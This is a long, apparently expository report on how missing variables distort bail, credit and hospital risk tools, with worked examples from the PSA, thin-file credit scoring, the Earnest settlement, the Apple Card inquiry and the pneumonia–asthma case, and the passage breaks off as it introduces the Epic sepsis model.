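# Omitted-variable failures in algorithmic decision tools and their lessons for AI objectives

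## How a scoring tool is built and where a factor can be left out

An algorithmic decision tool, or scoring tool, is a formula that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely a future event is. A judge may look at such a score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, as may a bank before granting a loan or a hospital before offering an operation. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) trace statistical models in American criminal justice back to the 1920s and count more than 66 million people living in places that use one popular bail tool.

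An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome or the value of the decision but appears nowhere in the tool. Every tool has some. Many do little damage, but others have seriously harmed defendants, borrowers and patients. The amount of harm depends largely on where in the tool the factor was left out. People who set goals for AI systems face a similar problem, because a goal precise enough to train a system on usually covers only part of what its designers value.

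### From record to decision

The bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine features, which are pieces of recorded information that a model takes as inputs. They are the person's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about earlier convictions, missed hearings and incarceration. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the initiative that helps American courts adopt the tool, lists three events that the PSA predicts. These are that the person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar, that the police arrest the person during release, and that the police arrest the person for a violent offence during release. Each event is a label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict.

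The fitted model predicts the label from the features. To build it, developers take past cases in which they know both, choose how much each kind of error counts, and use a computer to search for the weights that predict best. The PSA's developers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and turned the weights into points. They converted the points for missed hearings and for new arrests to separate scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violent arrest to a flag.

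To turn scores into recommendations, each jurisdiction draws up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision, from no extra conditions to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. The lines in that grid are the thresholds. The judge then decides, and may depart from the grid. Whoever builds the next tool will use records of whether the defendant was released and whether they returned to court.

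The people who run the PSA know that its nine features leave out relevant information. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore add an instruction to consider closer supervision in such cases. The guide also leaves the person's job, family and housing for the judge to weigh.

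Lending follows the same chain. The features might be income and repayment history, the label is default, and the lender picks a cut-off below which applicants get no loan. In hospital care, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) studied hip and knee replacement in *Prediction Policy Problems*. The operation costs about $15,000, takes months to recover from, and does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They took 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and built 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims. Their label was death between one and twelve months after surgery. They fitted the model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2 per cent of patients died in that window, compared with about 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

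In the simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients of medium risk instead averts 10,512 futile operations a year but postpones surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether that trade is good, because the model can't settle it.

The usual check on a score is calibration, which means that predicted risks match the rates at which the label occurs. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, a score of 1 on both scales went with a success rate of about 90 per cent, but a court that adopts the tool does not know its own rate until it has collected data. A score can also be calibrated for some groups and not for others. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 2*, one of a non-profit coalition's standards for criminal risk tools, describes calibration within groups, under which a score of 60 per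 cent should mean a 60 per cent chance of reoffending whatever group the person belongs to. When groups differ in their underlying rates, no imperfect score can have this property and also produce equal shares of false alarms in each group. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that Black and white defendants in Kentucky with the same PSA score had different outcome rates, and that the difference sometimes favoured one group and sometimes the other.

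Calibration compares the score only with the label. The label may differ from the intended outcome, which is what the decision maker wants to know. For example, a judge is concerned with crime, but the records contain arrests. Arrest is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended outcome. A score can match arrest rates perfectly and still misjudge who commits crimes.

### The statistician's formula

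Omitted-variable bias, in its textbook sense, is the error in a feature's estimated effect when the analyst leaves out a related cause of the outcome. The economist Angrist (2014), in *Regression Recap*, gives the formula in his lecture slides. For a feature A and a missing cause B it reads:

estimated effect of A = true effect of A + (effect of B × slope of B on A)

The slope of B on A is the average increase in B when A rises by one. If one unit of A truly adds 2 to the outcome, one unit of B adds 3, and the slope is 0.5, then people who differ by one unit of A differ in the outcome by an average of 2 from A and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from B. A model without B includes both amounts in its estimate of A's effect, which comes to 3.5.

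A larger sample does not remove the bias; it only brings the estimate closer to 3.5. The bias disappears if B has no effect or if B and A are unrelated. It can also hide an effect. If B's effect were −4 instead of 3, the estimate for A would be 2 − 2 = 0, and A would look irrelevant.

Angrist illustrates the formula with the wages of 2,434 American men. When schooling is the only variable in the regression, its coefficient is 0.132, or roughly 14 per cent more pay for each extra year. When he adds age, the parents' schooling, race, region and an aptitude test score, the coefficient falls to 0.087, or about 9 per cent. Men with more schooling also tended to differ in family background and test scores, so the first coefficient included pay associated with those differences as well as with schooling itself.

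Whether 3.5 is a mistake depends on the question. It correctly describes how much higher the outcome is, on average, among people with one more unit of A, while 2 describes how much the outcome would change if somebody raised A by one unit and left B alone. The blog post *Included-variable bias* (2025) objects to the name "omitted-variable bias" because the two regressions estimate different things, and each is equally "biased" as an answer to the other's question.

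### Why a model with a missing cause can still predict well

Someone who only wants a forecast, and who can see A but not B, will predict better with a coefficient of 3.5 on A than with A's true effect of 2. People with A = 10 have B = 5 on average, so their average outcome is 2 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 35. The model without B predicts 3.5 × 10 = 35, while using the true effect of A alone would predict 20, which is 15 too low. The coefficient of 3.5 includes the part of B that moves with A. The model still misses the rest of B, which makes individual predictions less precise but not consistently too high or too low.

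This is why the sociologist Allison (2014), in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis*, calls omitted-variable bias much less of an issue in prediction, where a missing variable matters only to the extent that adding it would improve the forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about decision makers, who in a pure prediction problem use the predicted outcome and never look at the coefficients.

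Leaving out a known cause can even improve predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient at 1, give or take 0.001, and another at 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is so noisy that shrinking it, perhaps to zero, may improve the forecast. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) explains more generally that a linear regression model that omits a true cause can have lower expected error on new data, because the gain from more stable estimates can outweigh the error introduced by the omission. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model contains the right causes.

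*Internal and External Validity when the Regression is Used for Forecasting*, from an online econometrics textbook, describes a regression on Californian school districts that predicts a district's test score as 698.9 minus 2.28 times its student-teacher ratio. The regression omits the share of pupils still learning English, among many other factors. A parent choosing where to live who knows only the student-teacher ratio can still use it to predict scores, but a superintendent cannot rely on it when hiring teachers to raise scores, because nobody knows how much of the 2.28-point difference hiring would produce.

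### When the gap does harm

The superintendent has a problem because she intends to act on the score. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish decisions like taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, from decisions like doing a rain dance, which only makes sense if it changes the weather. Medical scores often seem suited to the first kind of decision but are used for the second.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, construct a hypothetical case. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook. Fast-growing tumours shorten life. They also respond better to radiation, and the model has no information about that. The centre ends up withdrawing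 treatment from the very patients who stood to gain from it, they die sooner, and the gap in survival between fast and slow tumours widens. On paper the model now separates the two groups better than before.

*From algorithms to action* explains that a prediction of this sort holds on the assumption that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Good calibration does not solve this problem. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed patients' outcomes, and so was useless for the treatment decision.

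A forecaster who never intervenes can still go wrong if the relationship between A and B changes. If B no longer rises with A and instead averages zero, the true average outcome for the person with A = 10 in the earlier example drops to 20. The tool still predicts 35, even though the code has no bug and the data has no false entries. Allison thinks it plausible that correct causal models would hold up better over time and across populations, but he adds that people who need predictions now cannot wait for one. That seems right as a description of practice, and it also helps explain how tools end up being used in settings they were never fitted for.

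The link may also differ between groups from the start. Partnership on AI uses car insurance as its example. People who often drive to parties drive at night and have more accidents. An insurer that records only the hour of driving will charge more for night driving, so night-shift workers will also pay more. Night driving is associated with drinking in one group and with work in the other, but a single coefficient averages the two. Even if every entry in the insurer's database is accurate, the error remains because a column is missing.

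Deleting a feature can leave out a relevant factor, even when the motive is fairness. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A model without access to race has to treat every past arrest as equally informative. If race were included, the model could give less weight to arrests of minority residents.

All of this assumes that the label and the goal are sound. If they aren't, a complete set of features doesn't help and may make matters worse, because the tool predicts the wrong thing more accurately. For instance, one widely used American health algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, when the hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were.

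### Five places where a factor can go missing

Sorted by position in the chain from record to decision, the gaps fall into five places:

- Information about the person: a cause of the outcome, such as driving to parties, is absent from the features.
- Past treatment: earlier decisions changed the outcomes in the training data, and the model takes no account of them, so a dangerous condition can look mild because doctors treated it promptly.
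- Unrecorded outcomes: the label exists only for people who received a particular decision, since nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have come back to court.
- The label: the recorded outcome is a systematically distorted measure of the intended one, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The goal: the decision carries costs or benefits that the score does not count, such as a defendant's remorse when the question is how long a sentence should be.

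Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, discuss patients who start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome, so their records no longer reflect the risk of going untreated. Outcomes can also go unrecorded in a large share of cases. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

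Only some of these problems are omitted-variable bias in the statistical sense. A missing fact about the person or a missing treatment qualifies if it affects the outcome and is related to the remaining features. Unrecorded outcomes are a selection problem, and a bad label is a measurement problem. An incomplete goal can lead to a wrong decision even when every coefficient is right. Although the rest of this report uses "omitted variable" for all five, the distinction matters for repairs because adding a column of data may fix a missing fact about the person but won't fix an incomplete goal.

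### Is the fault in prediction or in design?

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the poor record of predictive tools in criminal justice on "shoddy construction". One review of 19 correctional risk tools found their validity moderate at best. They call algorithms fragile because a few human choices about what to predict, from which data and for which decision determine whether a tool helps or does damage. They disagree with the many critics who consider these tools beyond repair because the data come from a biased system and justice has aims no one can quantify.

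The main causes the two economists suspect overlap with the list above. Builders ignore the decision maker's other goals, which the economists call omitted payoff bias, and overlook outcomes that past decisions kept out of the records. The same forecast of rearrest therefore suits bail, where the law asks mostly about risk, much better than sentencing, where culpability and remorse count too. The economists also raise the override problem, which is deciding when a judge who has information the model lacks should go against the score. They argue that bad tools stay in use because buyers cannot tell them from good ones and no regulator requires a trial before use, the way the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

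The main example is a New York City bail tool that one of their research centres helped to build and that courts began to use in November 2019. The old tool recommended release for 31.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.1 per cent of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent. Part of that increase came from the city resetting the thresholds, using estimates of how far release could rise without more missed hearings. Judges then released 69.4 per cent of Black defendants and 72.0 per cent of white defendants, which reopened a small gap. This is a single tool described by its own builders, but it shows how much can change while the prediction task stays the same.

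In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate that tools for bail, medical testing, workplace inspections and college course placement would each save the government more than they cost. They restrict the claim to carefully built tools that match policymakers' objectives, and grant that poorly designed ones can be disastrous. The estimates therefore indicate what well-built tools could achieve, but provide little evidence about the average tool on the market. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues attached similar conditions to their earlier study of New York bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

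The diagnosis is most convincing for the label and the goal, because people choose both and could choose better. It is weaker when no record contains the missing factor. Careful statistical comparisons of strict and lenient judges can reveal something about the defendants whom judges kept in jail, but Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the override problem as unsolved. For some decisions, it may be better not to build a score.

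## Thin credit files and the use of group averages to fill them

American credit scores summarise what a person has borrowed and how they repaid it, using files that credit bureaus compile from lenders' reports. Someone who has borrowed little, or only from lenders that do not report, has a thin file. The scores leave out the person's job, savings and family support, which a bank considering a mortgage would like to know about.

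*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) estimates that about 69 million American adults, or 26.6 per cent, have no credit file or a file with at most two accounts. Far fewer have no file at all. In 2025 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, roughly halved its widely cited estimate of how many adults had no file in 2010. The number was lower still in 2020, at 7 million adults or 2.7 per cent, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. Another 9.8 per cent had a file with too little in it to produce a score.

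### How a borrowing record becomes a score

Five things mostly determine a score: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the amount of available credit in use, and the mix of loan types. Developers fit a model that predicts from such features whether the person will miss three monthly payments in a row within two years. They then convert the predicted probability of default, p, into points:

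score = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The constants a and b set the scale. Since b is negative, a higher score means a lower risk, and each halving of the odds of default adds the same number of points.

Credit scores are less precise for some people than for others, even though they look equally exact for everyone. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured precision by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 0.72 for those with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also lower for people who had once been 90 days late (0.72) than for people with no past default (0.82). One likely reason is that a default after a hospital stay looks the same in the file as a default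 after years of overspending, although the two borrowers may behave very differently afterwards.

### How noise pulls good borrowers below the threshold

Suppose a lender rates creditworthiness in points and approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 700. Applicants average 640, with a standard deviation of 50. The score equals true creditworthiness plus some random noise, so the lender's best estimate lies between the score and the average:

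estimate = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose an applicant's true creditworthiness is 740 and she happens to score 740. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25, then w = 2,500 / (2,500 + 625) = 0.8 and the estimate is 720, which is enough for a loan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50, w falls to 0.5, the estimate is 690, and the lender refuses.

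Among people with a noisy score of 740, true creditworthiness averages 690, so the lender's estimate is calibrated. But the lender still rejects a good borrower whom it would have accepted with a more precise score.

Noise can also help an applicant. If the average were 740, someone who deserved 680 would get an estimate of 692 from the precise score and 710 from the noisy one. Noise therefore does the most damage to good borrowers in groups whose average member falls below the threshold. This can happen without anyone calculating w, because when the entries in thin files are only weakly related to default, the weights that predict best will keep those people's predictions close to the average.

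### Better models or better data?

Blattner and Nelson studied how much noisier credit scores are for minority and low-income Americans, and whether the noise comes from the models or from the credit files. They linked credit files on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, with marketing data, property deeds and public information about lenders. They counted an enquiry by a mortgage lender as an application, and treated it as refused if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

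Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. This is a rough substitute. Among people who did get a mortgage, 42 per cent of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35 per cent of those who fell behind on the mortgage had defaulted on another loan.

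The widely used VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. Its AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants.

To see whether a better model would help, they trained their own on 364,979 applicants and up to 219 variables from the credit files. They tried a separate model for each group, in case the same entry meant different things in different groups. They also reweighted the data so that the smaller group counted as much as the larger. The results below are for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They show how far accuracy for the disadvantaged group fell short in the test data.

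| Model | AUC gap, minority applicants | AUC gap, low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| One XGBoost model for everyone | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate XGBoost models | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost with groups reweighted | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Separate models and reweighting barely changed the gap. The new model improved predictions for everyone, but they remained less accurate for minority applicants than for non-minority applicants. The AUC for minority applicants rose from 0.774 to 0.840, slightly above what VantageScore achieved for non-minority applicants in the same data.

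Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of credit file by thickness, past default and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Minority applicants were more than twice as likely as others to have a thin file with a severe default, one of the types for which scores predict worst. Group differences in file type accounted for 46 per cent of the gap in score accuracy between minority and other applicants, and 53 per cent of the gap between low-income and higher-income applicants.

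Most of the rest came from people with clean files, whose first default is harder to predict if they are poor or belong to a minority. Their incomes may be less stable, or they may borrow from lenders that do not report defaults. Blattner and Nelson tested the second explanation by adding records of payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive. The gap did not shrink, so extra data helps only if it contains the missing information.

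### How many more people would get a mortgage

A gap in AUC is a poor measure of how many people lose out, so Blattner and Nelson built a model of lenders who combine the credit score with everything else they know about an applicant, much as in the formula above. To estimate the model, they needed to know how often borrowers who were only just approved default. They measured this using the extra loans that American banks make just before regulators examine their record of serving poorer neighbourhoods. If these marginal borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, lenders must have good information about risk.

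Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. They then simulated a market in which both groups' scores were equally precise and applicants' true risks stayed the same. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4 to 45.4 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for others, which cut the gap from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The share of refusals that turned away a creditworthy minority applicant fell from 9.7 to 6.0 per cent, and the share of approvals that went to someone too risky fell from 14.1 to 5.1 per cent.

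Low-income applicants gained almost nothing. The gap in their approval rate fell from 17.8 to 17.0 percentage points, and the share of refusals that were mistaken rose. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision would roughly halve disparities for disadvantaged groups, but that holds only for minority applicants. The low-income estimates are less reliable because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

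The simulation assumes more precise scores without identifying any data that would produce them. It also assumes that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are, and it leaves out interest rates. I am therefore wary of the exact eight-point figure. The finding that retraining on the same files leaves most of the gap in place is much better supported, since it comes from direct tests with several kinds of model.

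Blattner and Nelson add that the problem may perpetuate itself. When lenders refuse people because of a thin file, those people lose a chance to add to it, so their next score may be no more precise than the last.

### A school's default rate in place of the student's own record

A lender who knows little about an applicant can look at similar people. In the formula, this means replacing the general average with the average of a narrower group, such as former students of the same college. The group average counts for more when the applicant's own record is thinner. Suppose two applicants both score 740, but former students of the first applicant's college average 680 and those of the second's average 620. With the precise score, their estimates are 728 and 716, and both get the loan. With the noisy score, the estimates are 710 and 680, and only the first applicant gets the loan.

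In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled a case about a variable of this kind with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. The variable was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education measure of how often each college's former students default. According to the settlement, filed in court as an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest gave each applicant for refinancing a subscore based on this rate until September 2017. Earnest's staff had chosen the model's variables and weights, which they hypothesized would predict default. Everyone from the same college had the same rate, however well they had managed their own debts.

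The attorney general alleged that the subscore was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms, and that using it broke federal and state law. She also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects and designed a later model partly to replicate decisions made under the earlier one. If so, the college average could have continued to influence decisions after Earnest stopped using it as a variable.

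Until June 2023, Earnest also allegedly refused applicants automatically if they had no green card or stronger immigration status, before considering whether they could repay. When staff recorded why they had refused someone, the drop-down menu allegedly lacked educational variables at times, so they picked another reason. A refused applicant might therefore never have learned that their college had counted against them.

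Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the cohort default rate and school rank, and end the automatic refusals. It must also keep an inventory of its underwriting models, test them every year for discriminatory effects, and report to the attorney general. The company denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

No court ruled on the claims, and the settlement gives no approval rates by race and no figures on how well the college rate predicted default. The settlement is therefore good evidence of what a regulator will object to, but not of how much harm the variable did. The rate may well have improved predictions on average. The objection is that it did so by penalizing applicants for other people's records, and that the penalties fell unevenly by race.

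### What the Apple Card inquiry could test

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference. Many people concluded that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes regressions on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision in every individual complaint the department asked about, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

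Spouses who considered their finances shared often had different credit files. In some couples, only one partner's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. The partner with the sparser file could get a lower credit limit even after paying every bill on time.

The inquiry was well suited to testing whether the bank treated women worse than men with the same file, but it could not show whether the files described women and men equally well. If a couple's mortgage is in the husband's name, comparing people with equal mortgage histories removes the difference the couple noticed. To test whether scores were noisier for women, the department would have had to compare predictions with later repayment, as Blattner and Nelson did, but its report describes only an analysis of lending decisions. The report also does not list the regression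 variables, so outsiders cannot check which differences were treated as legitimate.

The department warned that lawful credit scores can carry past discrimination forward, and gave payday loans as an example of one-sided reporting. Payday lenders do not usually report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often end up in credit files. A payday loan can therefore damage a borrower's record but is unlikely to improve it.

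### Can bank-account data fill the gap?

Many lenders and researchers reply that the missing information exists and lenders only need to collect it. Bank accounts show income, spending and savings, and unlike a college's default rate, they describe the individual applicant. But not all data about the applicant is useful. For some months, Goldman Sachs offered to reconsider people it would otherwise have refused because of a short or empty credit history if they let it see their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods Apple had on file. They could get a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

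Bank-account data does better, though the gains so far are small. Zhao and Cochran, who work with the non-profit research group FinRegLab, studied people who opened a new credit account in 2018 or early 2019 and checked who defaulted within a year. They compared logistic regression and XGBoost, each with and without bank-account data. The approval rates are for a cautious lender that accepts a default risk of up to 3 per cent.

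| Change to a logistic regression on credit files | Gain in AUC (from 0.8653) | Gain in approvals (from 65.18 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Add bank-account data | 0.0029 | 0.5 points |
| Switch to machine learning | 0.0178 | 2.5 points |
| Do both | 0.0201 | 3.0 points |

Zhao and Cochran found that the better model helped far more than the extra data. This need not contradict Blattner and Nelson, because Zhao and Cochran measure accuracy and approvals across all borrowers, while Blattner and Nelson ask why accuracy differs between groups. Blattner and Nelson's own machine-learning model also improved predictions for everybody. Research is divided on whether such models widen access to credit. Zhao and Cochran cite work by Fuster and colleagues in which machine learning increased some gaps between groups, and work by Albanesi and Vamossy in which it substantially increased access.

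Results for businesses suggest that bank-account data helps more where credit records are short. FinRegLab (2025) analysed more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders and found the data particularly helpful for judging young and financially constrained firms. A 2026 FinRegLab report on consumer lending draws on discussions with banks about how they manage machine-learning models, according to the project page *Machine Learning Underwriting Models & Cash-Flow Data*, so it is more a guide to practice than a new test of who gains access to credit.

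Evidence is still missing for consumers with the thinnest files. Zhao and Cochran's sample included only people who already had a loan and a bank account, and they dropped the few who had no credit score. Only 13 per cent of the people in their subgroup analysis had low or moderate incomes. They believe bank-account data would have helped more in a sample with more thin files, but say they cannot establish this from their data. Two large lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, funded the work.

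## Past treatment left out of the model

A hospital record can mislead even if it contains every relevant fact about a patient, because doctors' past decisions changed the outcomes in it. Researchers call this decision dependency. It differs from the problem with a thin credit file, which lacks facts about the borrower.

### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s a large American research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. Cooper and colleagues published an evaluation of the methods in 1997. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the most accurate models were never used on patients.

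Those models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used in the credit studies, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

These patients did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher than average, so a tool that followed this pattern would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

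The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had the asthma error too, but anyone could read the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

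Later work suggests that the caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, adds heart disease to the list. The old neural network had probably contained these patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

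Caruana and colleagues only suspect that early and aggressive care explains the results for lung disease and chest pain. Even for asthma, intensive care may not be the whole explanation. Caruana (2017) notes in lecture slides that people with asthma often seek help sooner. Patients treated at home might keep the benefit of seeking help sooner, but they would lose the benefit of intensive care.

### What happens when the ranking decides who goes home

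To see the size of the mistake, suppose a hospital has seen 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. Intensive care lowers the death rate for asthma patients from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and all 100 received it. The other 900 die at a rate of 10 per cent, whether they stay on an ordinary ward or go home.

A model fitted to these records predicts a risk of 5 per cent for asthma patients and 10 per cent for everyone else. Both figures match the data exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The hospital then needs to free 100 beds, so it sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk.

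| Deaths among the next 1,000 patients | Everyone treated as before | Model sends home 100 asthma patients | Hospital sends home 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with asthma | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 900 patients without asthma | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 95 | 110 | 95 |

Following the model's ranking causes 15 extra deaths. Sending home 100 of the other patients would have freed as many beds with no extra deaths. More data of the same kind would not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have confirmed the 5 per cent figure.

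Deleting the asthma feature helps only partly. The model would then predict a 9.5 per cent risk for everyone, which is less than half the risk that asthma patients face without intensive care. Deleting the feature might not remove the pattern either, because the real dataset also recorded wheezing, which the model could use as a proxy for asthma.

### Recorded risk and untreated risk

The hospital confused a patient's risk of dying with the risk the same patient would face without the intervention, here intensive care. Let X be the patient's features and Y the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, so the expected value of Y is the first risk. Let Y(0) be the patient's outcome without the intervention, so its expected value is the second risk.

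- E[Y | X] is the expected recorded outcome for patients with features X, under whatever treatment doctors gave them.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the expected outcome for the same patients if none of them received the intervention.

For asthma patients in the example, E[Y | X] is 5 per cent and E[Y(0) | X] is 20 per cent. An ordinary prediction model estimates E[Y | X], but a hospital deciding whom it can safely send home needs E[Y(0) | X]. The two are equal if nobody received the intervention or if it made no difference.

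In general, the recorded risk is a weighted average:

recorded risk = share untreated × risk of the untreated + share treated × risk of the treated

Suppose doctors had left a random fifth of the asthma patients out of intensive care. The recorded risk would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 per cent, which is still lower than the 10 per cent for other patients. In this example, the ranking is wrong whenever more than two thirds of asthma patients receive intensive care.

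A modeller can sometimes recover the untreated risk by looking only at untreated cases. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out the conditions in the course of testing whether language models notice the problem. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and three further conditions must hold:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of an untreated patient is the outcome Y(0) for that patient.
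- No unrecorded reason for treatment: among patients with the same features, those who received the intervention would have fared the same without it, on average, as those who did not receive it.
- Overlap: for every combination of features that the tool will score, some patients went untreated.

With T = 0 standing for "untreated", it follows that:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

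The first step uses the condition about reasons for treatment, which makes the untreated patients representative of everyone with the same features. The second step uses consistency. Overlap ensures there are untreated patients to average over. In practice, the modeller deletes the treated cases and fits the model to the rest.

Weighting gives the same answer. Treated patients get a weight of zero, and each untreated patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a patient with the same features goes untreated. If 20 of the 100 asthma patients went untreated and 4 of them died, each untreated patient counts five times, so the 4 deaths count as 20 deaths among 100 patients.

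Both methods fail when a reason for treatment goes unrecorded. Suppose doctors sent 80 of 100 asthma patients to intensive care, keeping out only the 20 who were breathing most easily, and nobody recorded how the patients were breathing. If one of the 20 died, the estimate from untreated cases is 5 per cent, although the risk without intensive care for the whole group is still 20 per cent. The estimate matches the original model's reassuring figure, and the error can't be found in the records because nobody observed what would have happened to the other 80 without intensive care. The modeller has to know how doctors made their decisions to judge whether the estimate is sound.

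The pneumonia data probably violated two of the conditions. Few asthma patients are likely to have gone without intensive care, and doctors surely noticed things that the 46 recorded features left out. A trial that withheld care at random would solve both problems, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it would usually be unethical. Editing the model by hand was a sensible but limited alternative. Doctors know that asthma should raise the risk, but the records contain little evidence of how much.

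Zhang and Coston describe the same problem outside medicine, at child-protection hotlines, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The staff want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do not investigate. In the historical data, however, some children did better because an investigation led to help for the family. A model that ignores this will give low risk scores to the kind of case in which help works.

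### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

In the pneumonia data, treatment distorted the outcome. A model's features can also reflect treatment, in which case the model may appear to predict an illness that doctors have already noticed.

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before their staff recognise the condition. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updated the score several times an hour. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics.

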